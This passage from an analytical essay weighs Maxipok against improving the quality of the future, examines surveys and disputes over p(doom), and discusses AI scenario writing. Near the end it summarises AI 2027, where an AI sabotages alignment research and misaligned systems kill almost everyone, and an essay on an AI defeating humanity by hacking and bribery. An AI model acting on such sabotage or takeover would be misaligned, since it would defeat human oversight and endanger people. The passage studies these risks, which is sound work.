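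The limit would have to fall in a narrow range. If it is too high, ordinary good futures fall well short of it. If it is too low, the world may be close to it already, and there is little to gain from humanity's long-term survival. A bounded theory also makes the value of present actions depend on how well life went in ancient societies or goes on distant planets, because these affect how close the total is to the limit. If there are vast alien populations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling humanity's contribution would be nearly twice as good, and human futures would vary continuously in value after all.

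MacAskill and Assadi add that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. They imagine the solar system filled with beings living very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone facing that future might be offered a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or make the suffering ten times as extensive. If that would be about ten times as bad, as it seems to be, they should accept only if the painless ending is more than 90% likely. (MacAskill and Assadi give the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently swapping the two outcomes.) Futures below zero could then vary enormously in value, which contradicts Dichotomy. And if goodness levels off near the common-sense utopia while badness keeps growing across 10²² star systems, even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and Maxipok would be exactly the wrong advice.

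This last step is less damaging than it looks. People often accept an upper bound on how good an outcome can be so that their choices don't depend on tiny chances of enormous goods. They could accept a lower bound on how bad an outcome can be for the same reason, perhaps one much further from zero than the upper bound. MacAskill and Assadi find any such lower bound very implausible, but without one, whether humanity should survive depends on a 1 in 10²² chance.

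### If the best is a thousand times better

Dichotomy might also be true because the best use of resources produces vastly more value than almost anything else. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium could be a computer that generates as much of it as possible per joule. A civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other future would have almost no value by comparison. They count the best use as vastly better if other positive uses of resources can be expected to yield, on average, less than a thousandth as much value.

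They reject one quick argument that the future will be either very good or nearly worthless, which is that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost all possible arrangements of car parts are worthless too, yet General Motors still builds working cars. The answer depends on how future civilisations are likely to use resources.

The evidence is mixed on whether some pleasures are far more intense than others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work similarly. Both could be true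 if intensity rises logarithmically within one kind of experience but differs hugely between kinds, such as eating ice cream and holding a newborn child.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience physically possible followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years contain about 1,200 three-day periods, so if you choose the ten good years, you are treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as your own best. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and human brains did not evolve for happiness. It is easier to cause a person terrible pain than great joy, probably because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much in that time. Other minds might not have this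 limitation. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim, which is even harder to assess if value depends on something other than pleasure, such as the appreciation of beauty.

### Shared resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, several groups might divide the universe between them. If one group controls 30% of the resources and makes valorium while the others make something nearly worthless, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible future. The value could be anywhere from 0 to 100% of the best possible, and a small increase in the first group's share would be a small, permanent improvement. The same applies to individuals who divide their wealth between selfish and moral purposes. This objection is strong because it holds even if some societies converge on the best values.

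There are two ways to weaken this argument. First, in *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt expects trade to make intermediate outcomes less likely, presumably because groups that want different things can each give up what they value less. Second, if there were many groups, surviving futures could cluster tightly, as Dichotomy requires. For example, if 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 20% chance of making valorium, almost every surviving future would be worth between 19% and 21% of the best. But anything that raised each group's chance from 20% to 25% would move the whole cluster, which Dichotomy says no action can do.

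MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value is bounded, or whether the best uses of resources are far better than others. Someone who gives some weight to theories on which futures fall into two clusters, and some to theories on which they spread out, should assign substantial probability to futures in the middle.

They then admit that this is too quick, because the stakes may be higher on some theories than on others. Suppose you give a 10% chance to a theory that supports Dichotomy and a 90% chance to a rival theory. The best future is worth 1,000 units on the first theory and 1 unit on the second. In expectation, the first theory contributes 100 units and the second 0.9, so you should act almost as if Dichotomy were true, even though you think it is probably false.

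More might be at stake if Dichotomy is true. One could argue that societies will converge if there are objective moral truths, and that less is at stake if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi answer that people could ignore objective truths, so their existence wouldn't guarantee convergence. They also consider whether more is at stake if value is bounded. They try several ways of putting rival theories on a common scale, such as assuming that all theories agree on the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. The best future is no better on any of these scales if value is bounded than if it is unbounded.

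Valorium is harder to dismiss. If all theories agree on the size of some ordinary difference, such as how much worse a stubbed toe makes the world, then the best future is much better on a theory that makes valorium a thousand times as good as the alternatives. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to a theory that makes it a hundred thousand times as good, and more again to one that makes it ten billion times as good. If each theory has a hundred times the stakes of the last but is a tenth as likely, each contributes ten times as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that such comparisons give too much weight to extreme theories. That is reasonable, but it rejects a method because of its implications without having a better one. The objection from divided resources doesn't depend on these comparisons.

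### Which changes last?

Maxipok could instead be right because only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. The world government looked bad because the 5% loss of value it caused lasted forever. If it collapsed after 10,000 years of a billion-year future, the loss would be only 0.00005% of the total, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would easily outweigh it. On this view, the effects of even world wars and global dictatorships eventually disappear.

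MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. An AI that replaced humanity would continue that civilisation in their sense. The narrower rule would therefore give no reason to work on alignment, which few defenders of Maxipok would want.

They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They suggest that someone could give an AGI the task of enforcing a constitution forever. Unlike human officials, an AGI can store exact copies of itself in many places and compare them with the original to check that its goals have not changed. Lock-in could also happen as space is divided up. Whoever reached a star system first could keep it indefinitely, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. They are very far apart, and defenders can put up clouds of dust and threaten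 to destroy what an invader wants.

Lock-in could also make the effects of much earlier events permanent. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire AGI within that period. Neither mechanism has been tried. Exact copying could preserve an AGI's goals, but the system would still have to apply an old constitution to situations its writers never imagined.

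In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said it was natural to worry that the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions would fade unless there was a lock-in event. He asked whether MacAskill's case depended on such an event happening soon. MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

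MacAskill has since estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance of an event by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance of one whose effects people could predict. The first estimate is low partly because he expects that an AI that took over would settle space itself, and that other intelligent life would evolve if a plague killed everyone. Cotton-Barratt is more cautious about lock-in. He doubts that people can usually predict the effects of their actions beyond a thousand years, and in *Beyond Maxipok* he suspects that most permanent arrangements would prevent later generations from reconsidering them.

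### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt replied to MacAskill and Assadi on the Effective Altruism Forum that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and shouldn't be expected to give the right answer every time. He argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might follow, so one counterexample does little to discredit it. MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a much stricter principle, that any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure he would have accepted that principle even when he broadly believed in Maxipok.

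He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most of the things people could lock in that lead away from the best futures would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been. These would be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The permanent 5% loss would be a rare exception. This is a good defence of Maxipok as a habit of thought, but it rests on an intuition about which lock-ins are likely. It also depends on the threshold for an existential catastrophe, which Greaves left open, because Maxipok gives no weight to lock-ins too mild to meet that threshold.

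Finally, Cotton-Barratt wanted practical guidance. Even if something can be better than reducing existential risk, people still need to know how to find it, and whether looking for it will work out better than sticking to Maxipok. Bostrom had similarly complained to Beckstead that a philosopher can keep weakening a principle until it is certainly correct but gives no guidance beyond "do what is best".

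MacAskill and Assadi more specifically suggest that people work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in charge when AGI arrives. People could try to improve these decisions, for instance by keeping any one company or country from controlling AGI. They could also postpone them through a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, or through treaties that expire unless governments renew them. The list is useful, but the 0.1% threshold is less so, because nobody can measure the value of the whole future that accurately. Maxipok also has a practical advantage. As one participant in Tremlett's symposium observed, more people will help to prevent extinction than will support a plan to improve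 the distant future.

### When extinction looks likely

In the world-government case, the risk was only 1%. If the risk were 20% and the government removed all of it, the sum would be 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15, and following Maxipok would be right. But the result depends on how much of the risk an action removes. If the government only reduced the risk from 20% to 19%, the sum would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.81 × (−0.05), or about −0.03, and forming the government would still be a mistake.

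Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, makes the comparison more general with a simpler model, which estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), S is the chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best feasible future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates this with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. Eliminating existential risk would raise S to 100% and add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising F to 100% instead would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

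The first three rows of the table below use figures from Forethought and MacAskill. The last two apply the same formula to a 90% risk. In the symposium, Greg Colbourn, a donor and campaigner for a pause in AI development, gave roughly that chance of superintelligence wiping out life on Earth this century if nobody stops its development.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Value of one more point of F, relative to one more point of S | Value of perfecting F, relative to perfecting S |
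| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Both ratios are above 1 whenever S is greater than F. So even when the risk of extinction is high, survival is the larger problem only if the chance of surviving is lower than the share of possible value that survivors could expect to achieve. Someone who agrees with Colbourn about the danger should put survival first by a wide margin if they expect survivors to achieve half of what is possible, but should still consider the quality of the future the larger problem if they expect survivors to achieve only 1%.

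Part of the disagreement over S is about what counts as survival. At the symposium, MacAskill put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life will reach a point of no return this century at perhaps 1–5%. His colleague Fin Moorhouse put the chance of its extinction at much less than 1%, but he counted a civilisation of AI systems as a survivor. Colbourn doubted that such systems would count as life or matter morally. In Forethought's model, a takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value lowers S even if they spread across the galaxy, so a low chance of extinction does not by itself imply a high S.

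Forethought also argues that a high risk of catastrophe makes preventing one less valuable than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The average F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one (38 ÷ 40), and the expected F drops to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth as much as the average suggests. Forethought acknowledges that high risk could instead go with a more valuable future. If AI systems can do far more with a given amount of computing than people now think, they could become dangerous sooner, but the future could also hold much more value.

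These ratios don't measure how easy either number is to change, and Forethought thinks that if the case for improving the future fails, this is probably why. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, while rules for space or the rights of AI systems usually require many governments to agree. New fields also take years to produce useful results, so Forethought thinks work on improving the future looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. People who expect AI to cause extinction very soon usually expect AGI very soon too, which gives them a reason to put survival first even if the two problems are equally large.

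## Does the choice between doom and safety distort priorities?

Dichotomy is a claim about how valuable different futures would be. People can reject it and still talk about AI as though it must end in doom or safety. Critics say this binary framing leads people to overlook the outcomes in between, distracts them from harms that AI already causes, and divides them into hostile camps. Critics often make these complaints together, but each needs its own evidence.

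### What a single p(doom) leaves out

Paul Christiano's two estimates showed how much p(doom) depends on which outcomes count as doom, but public figures often don't specify which outcomes they mean. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate of the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A war that killed a billion people would arguably fit both descriptions, though humanity could recover from it.

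Neither quotation includes a timeframe for catastrophe. A 20% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would justify emergency measures, while the same chance spread over three centuries would leave time for research and ordinary politics.

A person's p(doom) also depends on what they expect governments to do. Suppose a woman thinks the risk is 30% without a strong treaty and 5% with one, and gives the treaty a 40% chance. Her p(doom) is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. Her neighbour thinks the risk is 20% whatever governments do. Their p(doom) is the same, but only she thinks the treaty would reduce the risk, which gives her a strong reason to campaign for it.

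Some surveys try to specify this assumption in the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard. The poll adapted a question from a survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added word may explain little of that gap. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number. They also answered more than two years later than the researchers, after AI had advanced a great deal.

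A p(doom) of 20% also doesn't describe the other 80%. Someone who expects general prosperity in that 80% can concentrate on preventing catastrophe, but someone who expects a lasting oligarchy, too mild to count as doom, has a strong reason to work on how people share power.

### Offering five outcomes

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, allowed for more of these possibilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked participants to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good (such as people soon flourishing far more than today), good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

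Researchers answered in October 2023, and the results first came out in January 2024, then appeared in a journal in October 2025. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, which suggests that many researchers put most of their probability on the three outcomes in between. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.

Many of the researchers don't fit the stereotype of the optimist or the doomer. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

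Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three differently worded questions about extinction. In the table, "extinction" means human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Question in 2023 | Share answering 10% or more | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad outcome, as one of five | 38% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction | 51% | 10% |
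| Future AI advances cause extinction within 100 years | 41% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be a more probable cause than AI advances overall. Yet the share of people who gave extinction from loss of control at least a 10% chance was four percentage points higher. Different people answered each version of the question, and the gap could be due to chance.

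The difference in means is harder to explain. Participants gave a mean probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome when it was one of five options, but 16.2% to extinction caused by AI advances when the question stood alone. The five-outcome question assumed that machines had already surpassed human workers, which should have raised its figure, if anything. Some participants may have classed disempowerment as only "on balance bad". People may also give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to assign probabilities to four others, in which case asking only about doom inflates the answer.

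The wording of a question also affects the dates researchers predict. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

### Can governments use such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, so forecasters must be able to explain any estimate used to support a restriction. Insurers can use past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from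 large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or governance. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The median among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, was 0.38%.

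Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records could show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Being 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another.

Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their more basic objection still holds, because a good record on ordinary rare events would not show that someone can judge the risk from AI.

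Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities make people accountable, since others can check who has been right about AI progress. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and sees probabilities as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions. Short-range forecasts do provide such a check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that score in July 2025.

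That mistake is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that a high estimate is correct. Three-quarters of the people in Epoch AI's survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Their success in predicting benchmark results supports only their view of how fast AI improves, and they could still be wrong about what happens afterwards.

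Governments that ignore the numbers are still making a decision, because leaving AI alone is also a policy. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can justify calling it negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against policies that make sense at a 3% risk but not at 0.38%. If a precaution would be worth taking even at 0.1%, governments don't need to settle which group was right.

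### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Critics of the binary framing often add that talk of extinction distracts people from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced by gender and political ideology.

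One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

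In the June study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June.

The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the number of hypotheses. It is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

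| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

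If the headlines distracted people, these changes should be negative. Only one is, and it falls just short of statistical significance. It did not reappear in the June study, though that study had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one from each category.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction automatically makes people care less about other harms, but they don't test every kind of distraction. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor with one front page may have to choose between a story about extinction and one about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of one brief reading session, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. And they measured public concern rather than funding, legislation or research.

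### Laws, money and research

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, drawing on editorials, blog posts and interviews. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each claim, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

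They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, even though they usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies still respond to present harms when their reputations are at stake. In 2024, Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

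These examples show that present harms still receive attention, but the critics' claim is that they would otherwise have received more. Newsom's veto shows that supporters of one catastrophic-risk bill lost, not how much time legislators spent on it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. (One of the philosophers works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.)

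Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that alarm about extinction could, in principle, either reduce or increase the money and attention that AI ethics receives. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, while AI safety deals mainly with existential risk. Suppose each field receives 50 units of attention. If the total is fixed and safety rises to 70, ethics falls to 30. But if alarm about extinction draws in new people and the total grows to 150, ethics could rise to 80 even with safety at 70.

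Häggström describes two early attempts to find out which is happening. Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources after warnings about extinction multiplied in spring 2023, and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Häggström calls the evidence inconclusive. ChatGPT was making everything about AI more prominent in 2023, so nobody knows how much AI ethics would have gained without the warnings.

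Moving money from preventing extinction to reducing "present harms" also leaves open whose harms will count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on AI and the global South, argues that neither the contrast between utopia and dystopia nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what poorer countries face. It mentions that Kenya was already experiencing misinformation campaigns before large language models.

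### Hostile camps

The AI ethics and AI safety communities are often on bad terms. Häggström recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson once thought the two terms were more or less synonymous, then learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, while safety researchers rarely object to ethics research. He admits that he mostly sympathizes with the safety side. The pattern might also reflect who feels ignored, since people who already have the attention of presidents and prime ministers have little reason to ask others to stop talking.

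The binary framing explains only part of this hostility, because people in both communities think AI could do serious harm. They disagree about which harms are real and which deserve resources. Häggström adds a third group, the accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and thinks the quarrel makes little sense without them.

Several writers trace the choice between doom and safety to fiction. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi blame 1990s science fiction, in which humans are either eliminated by machines or become like gods with superhuman servants. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* felt that popular culture had polarised opinion. Fiction may explain where the two endings come from, but people unfamiliar with it could reach the same disagreement by argument.

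The two sides may also disagree because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, by contrast, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. Ignorance may not be the cause in either case, because someone who finds a danger implausible has little reason to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up to the 2022 tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

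Most researchers don't seem to belong to a camp. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. They also worried about many kinds of harm. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The public debate may look more divided than the profession because people with extreme views are more likely to speak up.

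### The "missing quadrant"

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose their own position. They sort views by whether people take each of two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects.

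Many heads of AI companies accept that AI is powerful but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's harshest critics share this view, because they rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep people safe. Other people understand the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed, and may resist self-driving cars even where they are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position.

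Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show the difference. Some enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply and ask how to make trials faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. For AI risks, they want a broad set of defences, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

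They propose asking how quickly AI changes society and what people can do in the meantime, rather than what the final outcome will be. This is useful, but bottlenecks may slow benefits more than harms. Clinical trials delay a new drug but not a terrorist's pathogen. Slow institutions can also be a reason to slow AI. Someone might support a pause because legislatures need ten years to adapt, without believing that superintelligence would make legislatures irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can buy time, but their chart makes it easy to mistake such a person for a technological determinist.

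In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) raises the practical objection that organisations redesigning themselves quickly often remove controls they later miss. He answers that the tools will arrive anyway, so keeping old habits isn't neutral.

Williams counts Narayanan among the sceptics of imminent superintelligence. He argues that these sceptics' best arguments suggest slower, more uneven and less dramatic change than believers expect, but don't show that AI will eventually lead to a different outcome. Williams largely shares their scepticism, but he thinks the believers might be right and that society should give this possibility heavy weight in its decisions. If bottlenecks only delay a catastrophe, they are valuable mainly because they provide more time.

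### In defence of a stark choice

The main argument for keeping the binary is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a country that handles AI badly and becomes poorer or less free may be able to recover. Treating extinction as one more point on a scale from good to bad could hide this difference. But the argument applies equally to a permanent dictatorship, so it actually supports a line between outcomes people can recover from and outcomes they can't, and many of the recoverable outcomes would still be terrible.

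*Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As its title suggests, the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction merely because it is unlikely. It justifies adding extinction to the list of concerns, but it doesn't justify removing the other concerns from that list.

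A clear line between doom and safety may also prompt action. In 2023, hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The subject soon reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. People could sign the statement even if they disagreed about how AI might cause extinction. A longer statement about a range of outcomes would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

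Policies can have sharp limits even if outcomes vary by degree. The law sets a maximum blood alcohol level for drivers, although the risk of a crash rises gradually with every drink. Governments could likewise ban a type of AI system without claiming that it would always lead to doom or that a ban would guarantee safety.

The framing seems to work less well on the general public. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations and two partner organisations, reports a test of AI messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider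 immediate harms more likely.

The think tank concludes that campaigns about everyday concerns could create public demand for laws that also reduce larger risks. That depends on which laws the public demands. Strict testing before companies release new models might protect children and also catch dangerous abilities, but a tax on automation could save jobs without changing the risk of an engineered pandemic.

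## What a detailed scenario is good for

If people struggle to connect extinction to their own lives, one remedy is to describe month by month how it could happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues did this in *AI 2027*, released in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report. *AI 2027* follows one very specific path, which is the approach that critics of single-scenario thinking distrust. They and their colleagues accept that many of the details are unlikely, but think the exercise is worthwhile.

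### One path, two endings

The team wrote the first few months of the story, then the next few, until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI has made its algorithmic research 50% faster. In 2027, China steals one of its models. AI takes over coding and then research, and is superintelligent by the end of the year. Researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging work on alignment, and someone leaks a memo about the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

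In one ending, the race continues. The AI builds a successor that shares its goals, and America and China both let AI systems run a booming robot economy. An agreement between the two countries seems to end the race, but the systems on both sides are misaligned, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. This works, although the company has too little time to be sure. Even this ending may leave a few people with enormous power.

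### What writing it down reveals

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says many people talked about an AI takeover but few had worked through what it would look like. A concrete story lets a sceptic point to the step that seems wrong. The AI 2027 team also compares its work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

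While writing the second ending, the team tried for some time to describe a longer slowdown, one that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't find a version of world politics that made it believable. Someone who argues for a slowdown in the abstract doesn't have to explain what China does in the meantime. The failed attempts don't prove that a longer slowdown is impossible. In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American government acts as the group hopes it will.

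*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, applies the same approach to the claim that AI would defeat humanity. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and any power of persuasion beyond that of a skilled con artist. It gives the AI an openly hostile goal so that readers can consider its abilities separately from alignment. The essay argues that the AI's speed, memory and strategic planning are still enough to make it dangerous. It also objects to assuming that a superintelligence will always find some way to win, because people who believe this have little reason to look for defences. A story about hacking, bribery and impersonation at least suggests what to defend.

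### In what sense is it a prediction?

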